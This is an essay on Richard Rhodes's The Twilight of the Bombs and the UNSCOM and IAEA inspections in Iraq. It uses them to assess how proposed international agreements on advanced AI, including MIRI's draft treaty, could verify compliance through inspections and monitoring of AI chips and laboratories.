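# Richard Rhodes's The Twilight of the Bombs and the Iraq Inspections as a Model for Verifying AI Agreements

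## Rhodes's book and the disarmament cases it recounts

*The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010), by the American journalist and historian Richard Rhodes, is a history of nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. It covers Iraq's secret bomb programme and the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, the division of the Soviet arsenal among four new states, South Africa's decision to dismantle the bombs it had built, and the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Most of these episodes raise the practical problem of how outsiders can establish that a government has given up a weapon it can hide.

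Governments that agreed to limit advanced artificial intelligence would face a similar problem. Each would want to know what the others were doing with their AI chips and could not simply take their word for it. Inspectors in Iraq spent years working inside a state that was trying to deceive them, so Iraq is a natural place to look for a model, though it is easy to draw the wrong lessons from it.

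The book is the last in a series of four. Rhodes won a Pulitzer Prize for the first, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), and followed it with *Dark Sun* (1995), on the hydrogen bomb, and *Arsenals of Folly* (2007), on the arms race. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Book review*, he originally meant to put the fourth book's material in the third. The reviewer found the fourth book the most journalistic and most prescriptive of the series.

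### The four parts

Rhodes calls his opening chapter "President Bush's Frankenstein". The title fits his complaint that Washington had helped Saddam Hussein with credit and military technology before going to war with him. Lauren Rutledge, reviewing *The Twilight of the Bombs* for the journal *Policy Perspectives*, thought he pressed this complaint too often. The first part of the book then follows the 1991 bombing of Iraq's nuclear sites and the postwar inspections, including the four days that inspectors spent stuck in a Baghdad parking lot with the documents they had found.

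The second part begins in Moscow in August 1991, when hard-line officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and cut him off from the case that held his nuclear controls. The Soviet Union broke up soon after and left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Rhodes tells how Senator Sam Nunn led the effort in Congress to pay for securing them.

The third part covers the return of Soviet weapons to Russia, the South African programme, Jimmy Carter's 1994 negotiations with North Korea, the Indian and Pakistani tests, and a flash over the Indian Ocean in the late 1970s that may have been an Israeli nuclear test. The fourth part returns to Iraq, covering the months before the 2003 invasion. In her review, also titled *The Twilight of the Bombs*, Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, singles out Rhodes's treatment of two false claims behind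 the nuclear case for war: that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and that it was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges.

### Inspectors and declarations

Two organisations carried out the inspections in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its routine system, called safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and plants and keeps accounts of them, and the agency uses cameras, seals and visits to check those accounts against what is physically there. The Wisconsin Project's *The Iraqi Bomb* describes the agency as having conflicting goals from the start, since its founders wanted it both to spread atomic energy and to make sure that nobody used the resulting projects to make bombs.

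A state's declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state declares ten kilograms of enriched uranium at one site and inspectors weigh ten kilograms there, the declaration is correct. If the state also runs a second plant that it never mentioned, the declaration is still correct but incomplete. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed sites, but no number of those visits can show that there is nothing undeclared elsewhere in the country.

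Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether countries' declarations were correct, and Iraq took advantage of this. Rutledge recounts that Iraq let inspectors into declared sites only and insisted on enough notice to clean up before they came.

The Security Council tried to close that gap in April 1991 with Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. The resolution created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes and to help the IAEA with the nuclear one. UNSCOM received intelligence from the United States and other governments, while the IAEA kept control of the nuclear inspections. According to the Wisconsin Project, the two organisations began to feud at once.

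Robert Gallucci, a State Department official who had helped draft the resolution, described UNSCOM's beginnings to James Sutterlin (1998) in *Robert Gallucci*, an interview for a Yale oral history of the United Nations. Nobody he spoke to in Washington or at the UN clearly understood what a "special commission" was. UN disarmament staff imagined a geographically balanced panel. Gallucci thought that might work for overseers but would be useless for people who had to carry out tasks in a bombed country. On the first day, UNSCOM consisted of the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, Gallucci, one staff member and a secretary. When Gallucci called Washington for help, many officials, especially at the Pentagon, felt they had already contributed enough.

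The four of them improvised. They chartered a Romanian aircraft. Coalition aircraft had bombed every place they wanted to visit, so they needed bomb-disposal experts. Private firms supplied some of these but would not travel without insurance, so UNSCOM bought it. Nuclear specialists came from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. The first team left in May 1991. By then Gallucci knew from intelligence that Iraq's nuclear declaration was false, and he saw that inspectors who kept to it would not get far.

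| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1991 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 687 and creates UNSCOM |
| May 1991 | The first inspection team goes to Iraq |
| June 1991 | Inspectors catch Iraq moving calutrons, machines for enriching uranium |
| September 1991 | Iraqi forces hold inspectors in a parking lot for four days |
| October 1991 | Resolution 715 approves plans for long-term monitoring |
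| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defects to Jordan; Iraq then releases many more documents |
| July 1997 | Richard Butler succeeds Ekéus as head of UNSCOM |
| December 1998 | Inspectors leave just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq does not let them back |
| December 1999 | The Security Council replaces UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC |
| November 2002 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA resume inspections |
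| March 2003 | Inspectors leave; the United States and its allies invade |

Relations worsened over the years. Butler recalls in *A Glimpse of Terror*, the first chapter of his memoir, that by March 1998 all his meetings in Baghdad were hostile. According to a summary of Rhodes's account by his publisher, Penguin Random House, Iraq destroyed its nuclear infrastructure in secret, which set the stage for the second war. That decision did lasting damage to both sides, because a government that disarms without inspectors present loses the best proof that it did so.

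### Whose story it is

Rhodes built the book largely from the testimony of people who were there, and Gallucci's dominates the Iraq chapters. This testimony adds colour to the account. George Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, quotes Gallucci telling Rhodes how he hired cars from Avis, packed first-aid kits for medical support, and, for secure communications, used a book cipher that took about three days to decode "Hi, Mom".

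Relying on Gallucci's account also has drawbacks. Some readers come away with the wrong idea of who was in charge. Rutledge, for example, calls Gallucci the head of UNSCOM, but he was the deputy executive chairman, under Ekéus. The Carnegie Endowment gives his term as April 1991 to February 1992. The car chases and the parking lot standoff happened in those ten months, but the long monitoring effort, Kamel's defection, and the collapse of 1998 came later. Ekéus stayed until July 1997 and gives whole chapters to monitoring and to the defection in his memoir, *Iraq Disarmed* (2023). Anyone who learns about the inspections mainly from Gallucci will probably overrate surprise raids relative to paperwork.

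Gallucci was also a party to the feud. The Wisconsin Project reports that many inspectors believed the IAEA's timidity wasted good leads, and an account told mainly by UNSCOM's second-in-command will tend to favor that view. His memory was also incomplete. In 1998, seven years after the events, he told Sutterlin that he could not clearly remember the meeting at which Washington put his name forward, and that he could not say whether UNSCOM had been an American idea. Rhodes's book came out twelve years after that interview. These problems don't make the account unreliable on the main events, which the UN's own records cover well, but the dialogue and the claims about who deserves credit call for some care.

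### "The world would rise up against cheaters"

Rhodes uses these stories to argue that governments can and should abolish nuclear weapons. The usual objection is that someone would cheat, and Woolf quotes his reply that "the world would rise up against cheaters". He compares the task to public health, a discipline built from many parts, which reduced infectious disease so much that it is no longer the leading cause of death. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces his list of the parts already available against the bomb, which includes accounting for materials, treaties, security guarantees, inspection, sanctions and, last, "forceful disarming if all else fails".

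Reviewers admired Rhodes's storytelling but were mostly unpersuaded by his forecast. Woolf doubted that governments had the will to abolish nuclear weapons, because the Senate was unlikely to approve even a ban on nuclear tests, France, China, India and Pakistan might not join deeper cuts, and most nuclear-armed states still believed that their weapons kept them safe. Perkovich had a similar worry and added that rising powers resent rules that favour countries that already have the bomb. *Bombendämmerung* (2011), the Physics World review, instead argued that nuclear weapons are useless and already fading, since more countries dropped weapons programmes than started them in the twenty years the book covers, and that the sensible course is to let them rust. Rhodes twice allows that abolition might require a war against a country that refuses to disarm, and such a war would kill a great many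 people, which nuclear weapons have not done since 1945.

Rhodes has decent answers to some of this. South Africa's leaders also believed that their bombs kept them safe, and they changed their minds. But they did so as the Soviet threat receded and as the white government faced handing power, and the bombs with it, to a black majority. Woolf argues that states may not reconsider until their security environment changes considerably, so the South African case partly supports her point. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the weapons on their soil, but Russia's invasions of Ukraine since 2014 have made that example harder to recommend.

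The cases give Rhodes a better argument against the advice to wait. Bombing and inspectors ended Iraq's programme, which did not fade on its own. The Soviet successor states handed over their weapons after long negotiation and a good deal of American money. The Physics World reviewer calls the money "fulsome bribes", which more or less concedes that somebody had to pay.

Rhodes's own chapters are the best evidence against the sentence about cheaters. Iraq cheated on its safeguards through the 1980s, and the world did not rise up. A coalition went to war over Kuwait, and inspectors learned the extent of the nuclear programme afterwards. In 2003 the United States and some allies acted against Iraq as a supposed nuclear cheater, on evidence that Rhodes shows to be false, while inspectors in the country were finding no revived programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968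 agreement under which most states renounce the bomb, and then tested a bomb. If the flash over the Indian Ocean was an Israeli test, nobody did anything about it. The cases support the more modest claim that inspectors with a strong mandate can take apart a hidden programme even when the host is hostile and their own sponsors are lukewarm. They leave open whether anyone will act on what inspectors find.

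### Rhodes among AI researchers

In the 2023 podcast episode *Richard Rhodes*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Rhodes whether he knew that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had become a cult classic among people working on AI. Rhodes did not. Patel explained that they saw a parallel to their own field in the early chapters, where a few physicists notice a chain reaction and work out where it leads. AI researchers had similarly noticed that larger models get predictably better, and had extrapolated from that trend.

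The blog post *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* also appeared in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. A researcher in AI governance published notes on the first three volumes of Rhodes's series and rated *Dark Sun* the most useful for governance. The researcher valued its account of early plans for international control, whose success depended on details such as how to verify a treaty and whether one step in the supply chain was enough of a bottleneck to build a regime on. The same reader distrusted Rhodes whenever he moved from narrative to sweeping conclusions. For example, Rhodes used a study which found that nuclear-armed states lost disputes about as often as they won them, but such a count leaves out every dispute that a weaker state never dared to start. Perkovich had reached a similar verdict on the fourth book, which he found great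 on the story but less convincing on the future.

The notes cite Rhodes's series only through the third volume. No known text on AI cites *The Twilight of the Bombs*, which is a little odd, because it is the volume that recounts on-site inspections.

Rhodes's remarks on AI are brief. He told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and that people have no idea what is coming. He favoured restricting it by law, as governments had tried to do with nuclear weapons, with "some success".

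Rhodes admires the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. As he describes it, inspectors would go wherever and whenever they liked. If they caught a country building a bomb, the others would try diplomacy, then conventional war, and then build their own bombs, with perhaps six months or a year to do so. Patel objected that diplomacy and wars take so long that the cheating country might finish first. Rhodes answered that everyone would already know how to build the weapon, so the scheme would work like a longer delivery time, just as storing warheads ten miles from their missiles turns a thirty-minute war into a three-hour one. The Acheson–Lilienthal report was more pessimistic about inspection than Rhodes suggests. It argued that policing alone would fail and called for an international authority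 to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants outright.

Rhodes also told Patel that the IAEA accounts for all the world's warheads and may inspect anywhere without asking permission, with North Korea as the exception. Both claims are wrong, because no international agency keeps an inventory of the nuclear powers' warheads and IAEA inspectors enter a country on terms its government has agreed to.

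## Who inspects, and with what right of entry

Iraq agreed to its inspections too, but only because the alternative was more war. The Security Council wrote the terms a few weeks after the coalition had driven Iraqi troops out of Kuwait.

### What Iraq accepted

Under Resolution 687, the formal ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted its terms. Iraq then had fifteen days to declare its nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons, and longer-range missiles. Inspectors would check the declaration on site and see to the removal or destruction of whatever the resolution banned. Monitoring would follow, to detect any revival of the banned programs. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

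The clause that mattered most to inspectors let UNSCOM name sites that Iraq had left off its declaration. David Kay, an American official at the IAEA who led early nuclear missions, explained how this worked in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). He carried documents in which Ekéus had designated a site, and he made them official by countersigning them. At the gate he would announce that the team could go anywhere in Iraq, without limits. This was a surprising power for an IAEA employee. According to Rhodes's opening chapter, the agency's inspectors had visited the Tuwaitha nuclear complex every six months before the war but had seen only parts of three of its almost one hundred buildings.

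In June 1991 Kay found that the right of entry did not guarantee that his team would get past a locked gate. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had told his inspectors to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice, and 48 if possible. American satellites had spotted Iraq moving some large, odd-looking objects, but whenever the team asked to inspect a base, guards turned it away or the objects had already been moved. So Kay misled his minders by telling them he would be driving "toward" the base they had been discussing. The next morning his driver made a U-turn across the highway and arrived without an escort at a different base.

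Kay was in charge of the inspection that day. The base commander refused to let him in but offered him the use of the water tower, apparently not knowing what was on the base. Ninety seconds into the inspectors' video, dust clouds rise at the back of the base, where a convoy of more than 85 vehicles was leaving by an exit that the satellite analysts had missed. Inspectors drove around and photographed the convoy while Iraqis fired shots. Rhodes told Daily Kos (2009) that this was "real cowboys and Indians stuff" and credited the chase to "Bob Gallucci and his gang". Kay does not mention Gallucci in his account.

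### Blix and Ekéus

Kay worked for Blix and admired Ekéus, so he saw both sides of the feud between the IAEA and UNSCOM. Part of the feud came from the resolution. The first draft gave the IAEA no role. France insisted on one, and as a compromise the Council gave the nuclear work to Blix personally and kept it away from the agency's board of governors, where Iraq nearly always had a seat. But UNSCOM kept the power to designate sites, so Blix was responsible for the nuclear inspections without fully controlling where they went.

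Intelligence officers worsened relations between Blix's IAEA and Ekéus's UNSCOM. They briefed UNSCOM in New York first and then flew to Vienna, where they refused to speak inside the UN building and made everyone come to the American mission. Blix and his deputies concluded that Ekéus was conspiring with the spies. Kay thought Blix and his deputies had never dealt with intelligence officers, whose job requires them to say less than they know. Blix and Ekéus were both Swedes with a history in Swedish politics, and Kay and Gallucci eventually asked them to stop speaking Swedish to each other because they got on better in English.

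They also disagreed about what inspection was for. Blix wanted to return quickly to ordinary safeguards, while UNSCOM regarded the work in Iraq as open-ended. Most IAEA members accepted safeguards in order to get technical help and did not want surprise visits to become normal. After the June mission, some of the IAEA's own inspectors told Kay that he had put their lives in danger, because other governments would now expect them to arrive unannounced too. Kay's accounts tend to favor him, but the agency did move toward his position. Blix's first plan for permanent monitoring provided for unannounced inspections and treated intelligence as essential.

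### Four days in a parking lot

Rhodes tells the September standoff largely through Gallucci, who was there. By then the inspectors were much better prepared than when they had used hired cars and a book cipher. Gallucci later became a dean at Georgetown University, whose student newspaper, The Hoya, reports that the team had rehearsed in another country, studied intelligence and carried secure radios.

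On Monday 23 September the inspectors made a surprise search of a building in Baghdad and found papers that apparently showed work on nuclear weapons. The European Stars and Stripes (1991) reported the next morning that Iraqi soldiers had taken the papers back and held the team for more than twelve hours. The inspectors then found a second set of documents and refused to give them up. Iraq said the team could leave only without the documents. About forty inspectors stayed in the parking lot of Iraq's atomic energy commission, some with papers hidden in their clothing.

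In the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991), Iraq's ambassador complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. This legal argument was weak, because a list of who worked on a secret programme is good evidence about the programme. It was not absurd, though, because such a list is also useful to anyone planning to recruit or kill those people.

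The team had a satellite telephone, which Kay set up wherever he stopped, partly because it intimidated guards. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the inspectors used it during the standoff to report their findings to the US State Department. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called Kay a CIA agent, and the UN later apologised. Aziz was probably wrong about Kay, but an international inspector who phones his findings to one government should expect to be accused of working for it.

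UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq let the team leave with the documents after four days, following a Security Council threat of enforcement. The inspectors' nerve made the story famous, but only the Iraqis in that parking lot were armed. The team could refuse to hand over the documents and could let the world know where it was. Anything else it did would have failed without a united Council and a coalition that had beaten Iraq seven months earlier.

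Blix told Kay that this mission was his last. Kay had been sending his daily reports to New York as well as Vienna, and continued after he was ordered to stop. He left the agency in early 1992.

### How the right wore away

Iraq bargained down the inspectors' right of entry without ever formally withdrawing its consent to Resolution 687. In 1996 Ekéus accepted special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, under which only a few inspectors could go in at first. In late 1997 Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, defused a crisis by agreeing that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight "presidential sites". Iraq stopped inspections of new sites in August and the remaining monitoring in October. In December Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the bombing began. Most of the concessions looked reasonable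 compared with a war, but by the end the inspectors, who had started with a right to go anywhere, had to negotiate for access.

The inspectors' only regular means of pressure was sanctions, which Kay disliked from the start. He thought they ruined the apolitical middle class, the one group that might have threatened Saddam, and spared officials and soldiers. Within three months he was urging colleagues to move fast because he did not believe governments could keep sanctions in place for long. The members of the Security Council did gradually become divided. Kay compared the situation to the Rhineland between the world wars, where well over a thousand inspectors went only where the Germans told them to because the French and British governments did not want to act on what they already knew.

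In January 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped collect eavesdropping intelligence used in American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The *Post* report, which the Institute for Public Accuracy reproduces, relied on Annan's confidants, so its account of the evidence is second-hand.

Kay's interview helps explain how inspections could be used for spying. The IAEA had hardly anyone who had worked on a bomb, so the experts came from national weapons laboratories. Intelligence agencies supplied the leads, and after each mission Kay, on Ekéus's instructions, told them where they had been wrong, to improve the next leads. The arrangement was sensible and helped inspectors find things. But the channel used to send the agencies corrections about calutrons could also be used to send them the location of Saddam's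 bodyguards. Kay said that the dependence troubled him at the time.

### "Comply or else"

By August 2002 inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years, and the US government was openly considering an invasion. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq* (2002) proposed a third course, drawn up after discussions that included Ekéus and Gallucci. Jessica Mathews, the endowment's president, called it coercive inspection, meaning that a state accepts inspection under threat of force.

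The Security Council would create a mostly American force, with an armoured cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, an air-mobile brigade in eastern Turkey and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The civilian head of the inspectors would choose the sites without interference from the Council and decide whether soldiers should accompany the inspectors. The force would close the roads and airspace around a site with minimal warning and could attack anyone who broke the closure. If Iraq refused inspections or repeatedly obstructed them, the penalty would be the overthrow of its government.

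Mathews saw a weak point in her own plan, which was that a threat produces compliance only if complying removes the threat. The United States would have to renounce any attack of its own for as long as inspections were working, and Saddam would have to believe it. Otherwise he would want to keep whatever weapons he had. Washington would also have to avoid using the force's access for other purposes, presumably a lesson from the 1990s.

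The Council never created the force, but American troops gathered in the region anyway, and Iraq let inspectors return in November. The threat had gained them entry, as Mathews had predicted, but nobody made the promise that was supposed to accompany it. Four months after returning, the inspectors had to leave with their work unfinished, and the United States invaded.

### A council of two

AI has no equivalent of Resolution 687, but people have started drafting one. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, published the full text of a proposed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition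 would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation), supervise training above 10^22 FLOP, and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

At those facilities access is generous. American and Chinese inspectors would both be physically present, and a supervised training run could not start until both had approved it in writing. For suspected sites elsewhere, the draft has challenge inspections, which are inspections at short notice of a place where someone suspects a violation. Scher and colleagues modelled these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical arms. The main differences from Iraq are these:

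| | UNSCOM in Iraq | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks an undeclared site | UNSCOM | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Notice | None required | Entry within 24 hours |
| Who picks the inspectors | UNSCOM and the IAEA | The inspected and requesting states must both approve them |
| Limit on number | None | 20 a year in each country |
| Last resort | Action through the Security Council, and in practice American and British bombing | "Protective actions" by any member state |

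Blix used to give 24 hours' notice of an inspection, and Iraq used the time to load trucks. The draft partly deals with this by letting officials watch the site during the notice period and search people and vehicles as they leave. That would help stop someone from removing thousands of chips, but it would do little to stop someone from erasing the records of what the chips had been doing, which takes minutes and doesn't require taking anything off the site. If Iraq had been allowed to approve its inspectors, it would have rejected Kay.

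The consensus rule is a bigger problem. The Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members, must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Neither the council's rules nor those for challenge inspections require a member to stand aside when the suspected site is its own, so either country could block an inspection of itself. MIRI borrowed the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the rule that makes one hard to block. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

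Under an earlier draft, the council would approve these inspections by majority vote. That would work better in a larger council, where other members could outvote the suspect. In a council of two, a majority requires both members, so the suspect could block the inspection.

Besides the council, Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China each run their own verification, using spies, informants and national technical means, the treaty term for satellites and other remote sensing. The coalition's technical staff would share everything they learned with both countries. If Washington presented good evidence about a site in China and Beijing vetoed an inspection, Washington could learn something from the veto, but it could also draw the wrong conclusion. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors' access to sites that turned out to contain no weapons, and many outsiders concluded that it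 was hiding some.

After a refusal, the council can call for sanctions, but again only by consensus. A state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could take protective action without a prior vote. It could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the building, normally after trying milder measures. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but if the attacker is one of its two members, the consensus rule would seem to let that member block any censure.

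Scher and colleagues list UNSCOM and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of December 1998, among the precedents for these actions. They add that precedents show only that a measure is feasible. That caveat matters here because Desert Fox, which punished Iraq for obstructing inspections, also ended them.

### Taking the accuser out

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They observe that states do not invoke formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They therefore propose inspections that do not depend on a state making an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and an anomaly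 would automatically trigger an inspection.

Triggering inspections automatically fixes a real defect, because diplomats have many reasons to keep quiet about a suspicion. But the proposal leaves open how to calibrate the triggers, and a trigger set low enough to catch a careful cheat will also send inspectors to many innocent data centres. More importantly, guards can still refuse to admit inspectors after an automatic trigger. Iraq's guards turned Kay away, but not because of who had accused them.

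Others have proposed an "IAEA for AI", an idea that OpenAI's leaders floated in 2023 and a 2025 proposal revived. A standing agency with its own staff would be harder to dismiss as a tool of one government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new body for that reason, although they would not give the job to the IAEA. Experience in Iraq suggests two cautions. The first is that governments that join such an agency also help to run it, which is how Iraq came to sit on the board of the body inspecting it. The second is that the agency has to find experts. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. UNSCOM made up for its own shortage by borrowing specialists from governments, and was then accused of spying.

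### Two countries that nobody has defeated

The obvious objection to using Iraq as a model is that Iraq had to accept inspections because it had lost a war. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, enormous economies and vetoes in the Security Council. No coalition will station troops on either country's border to force it to open a data centre. If they accept inspection, it will be because each wants to inspect the other, and either will be able to end the arrangement.

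Inspection on those terms has a decent record. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In their data, 95% of the inspectors in two-country treaties come from the parties themselves. The drawback is that negotiators have to write everything into the treaty beforehand. Kay recalled American and Soviet negotiators arguing at length over how to measure a vehicle leaving a plant before they settled on a yardstick, because a tape measure might have had some other use.

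The Iraqi model could still apply to other countries. The coalition MIRI proposes would cut off chips to countries that stayed outside it and, as a last resort, use force against a secret project in one of them. Two great powers with a common interest could impose terms on a smaller country like those the Security Council imposed on Iraq. That doesn't mean they should, and the smaller country might object that neither power had accepted such terms for itself.

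### The laboratories

In Iraq the state owned the evidence, whereas private companies own most of what an AI inspector would want to see in the United States, and they guard it from each other as well as from China. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a supervised training run would have to give the coalition's staff access to all its training code and data.

Scher and colleagues reply that nuclear inspectors already handle commercial secrets. IAEA safeguards agreements oblige the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and staff who leak them face criminal penalties. Their draft adds supervised access, logs of who looked at what, and a ban on taking storage devices out of the building. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the private companies that own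 the plants have adapted to their presence.

These answers are fair but incomplete. Kay, who knew the IAEA from the inside, thought that nothing classified in the UN system was secure. In about 1988 he had to rewrite the agency's confidential safeguards report after *Der Spiegel* published a leaked copy and misread it. A resident inspector at an American reactor works for the American government, which is not trying to build a rival reactor. An IAEA inspector can also weigh uranium without learning how to build a better centrifuge, whereas inspectors under MIRI's draft would have to read the training code to confirm that it used only approved techniques, and in AI the technique is often the secret. The draft also requires the coalition's staff to share everything with Washington and Beijing without filtering it, so an American company's information would reach the Chinese government even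 without a leak.

For now, American companies face a much milder form of inspection. Reuters (December 2026) reported that six had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary. Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor enters by invitation, and no foreign government gains a right to inspect anything. The audits could make the companies more careful and get them used to outsiders reading their records. But Beijing would not learn from the audits whether an American company was keeping an agreement, and they do not cover laboratories in China.

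## Finding what a state has not declared

Even inspectors who can enter any building in a country need to know which ones to inspect. Before 1991 the IAEA had almost no way to find out, and as a result Iraq came close to building a bomb.

### A quarter of Tuwaitha

*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that the programme involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. Much of the research took place at Tuwaitha. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the reactors, fuel laboratory and store Iraq had declared there took up little more than a quarter of the site. Rhodes writes in his opening chapter that earth banks a hundred feet high divided the complex, so someone touring one part could not see new buildings going up in the next.

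The inspectors were measuring the uranium that Iraq had declared, as governments had asked them to. The IAEA could also demand a special inspection elsewhere, but Davis and Kay note that it had never done so, and that no government had asked it to in Iraq or offered it grounds. Some governments did have grounds, and Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, gives the example of a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, which American aircraft bombed on the third night of the war. The US government knew that the plant also made uranium concentrate, but the IAEA did not. The agency might well have turned the information down, because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

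The agency's own files contained other clues. Iraq bought 138 tons of uranium concentrate from Portugal in 1980 and more than 200 tons from Niger in early 1981, and reported both purchases. Iraq had no reactor that ran on natural uranium and no declared way to enrich it. Rhodes notes that nobody has publicly admitted to asking what the uranium was for.

Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the programme, understood all this. When Saddam asked him whether staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would hinder the secret work, he immediately said no. Kay (1993) heard this from Jaffar and, in *Iraqi Inspections*, counted it among the most important lessons of the affair.

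Even the declared material was less secure than it looked in the accounts. Iraq held highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel, which inspectors checked in November 1990. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all of it after that visit and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991.

### Giant frisbees

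The main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Before the war, somebody had passed on a low-grade tip that it might be nuclear, but photo interpreters were not convinced because they could see no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power supply. The plant did have a power supply, of about 150 megawatts. Early in the war, a pilot with ordnance left over from another mission hit the largest building. Photographs taken two days later showed five huge cranes pulling what Kay calls "giant frisbees" out of the damaged building. Bombers then flattened Tarmiya and an identical site at Ash Sharqat, though nobody yet knew what the sites were.

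The first inspection team reached Tarmiya in May 1991. Iraq said the site had made transformers. Thorne records that it had far too much electrical equipment for that, but the Iraqis had stripped the buildings and the team could prove nothing. Kay and another inspector say in the Wisconsin Project's article that the IAEA's managers wanted to report that everything was in order, but a minority of inspectors, mostly American, refused to agree. They wanted to know why Iraq had left some bombed buildings alone but completely removed others, including their foundations.

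Meanwhile American photo interpreters had watched Iraqis bury large objects beside Tuwaitha and had assumed the Iraqis were clearing up. As the inspectors left, the Iraqis dug the objects up again. Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that, by pure luck, the interpreter who noticed this had also worked on wartime pictures of another suspicious site and remembered the shapes, though he still couldn't say what the objects were.

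The answer came from people who had worked with the machines. An Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country during the first inspection and described a huge project for separating uranium electromagnetically. Veterans of the American programme that had used the same method in the 1940s studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. The experts who reviewed the inspection data included John Googin of Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A profile by Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, credits him with quickly spotting where Iraq was building separation plants. It also says that missiles then destroyed every site he identified. That cannot be right for Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, which were already in ruins.

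The machines were calutrons. A calutron turns uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and sends it through a strong magnetic field. Uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, is slightly lighter than uranium-238, so its path bends more sharply and it lands in a separate collector. The "frisbees" were iron poles for the magnets, about four and a half metres across. The United States had abandoned the method once it had a cheaper one, and hardly anyone expected to see it again. But the method was not secret. A writer in the Los Angeles Times (1991) had a 1958 book that described the equipment in detail and explained how to overcome the hardest problems.

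Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* describes the calutrons at Oak Ridge, and inspectors could have read it, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that it helped them too. Davis and Kay cite the book only for the trouble the Americans had in scaling the machines up. Neither they nor Thorne credits it with any part in the identification.

After Kay's team photographed the convoy carrying the magnets, Iraq relented. On 7 July it declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium. At Tarmiya, eight of the seventy planned separators were running. At full capacity the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs, though Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq would have got it to work.

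### What the documents added

Inspectors also wiped surfaces and collected water and soil, then looked for particles whose mix of isotopes would show that someone had enriched uranium or made plutonium. Environmental sampling later became a standard IAEA method, but Kelley, a deputy leader of the agency's Iraq team, thinks it added little at the time. Several samples gave false positives because of contamination at the IAEA itself, and Iraq was accused of things it had not done. Sampling Iraq's rivers was more useful, because it helped show that Iraq had no hidden plutonium reactor.

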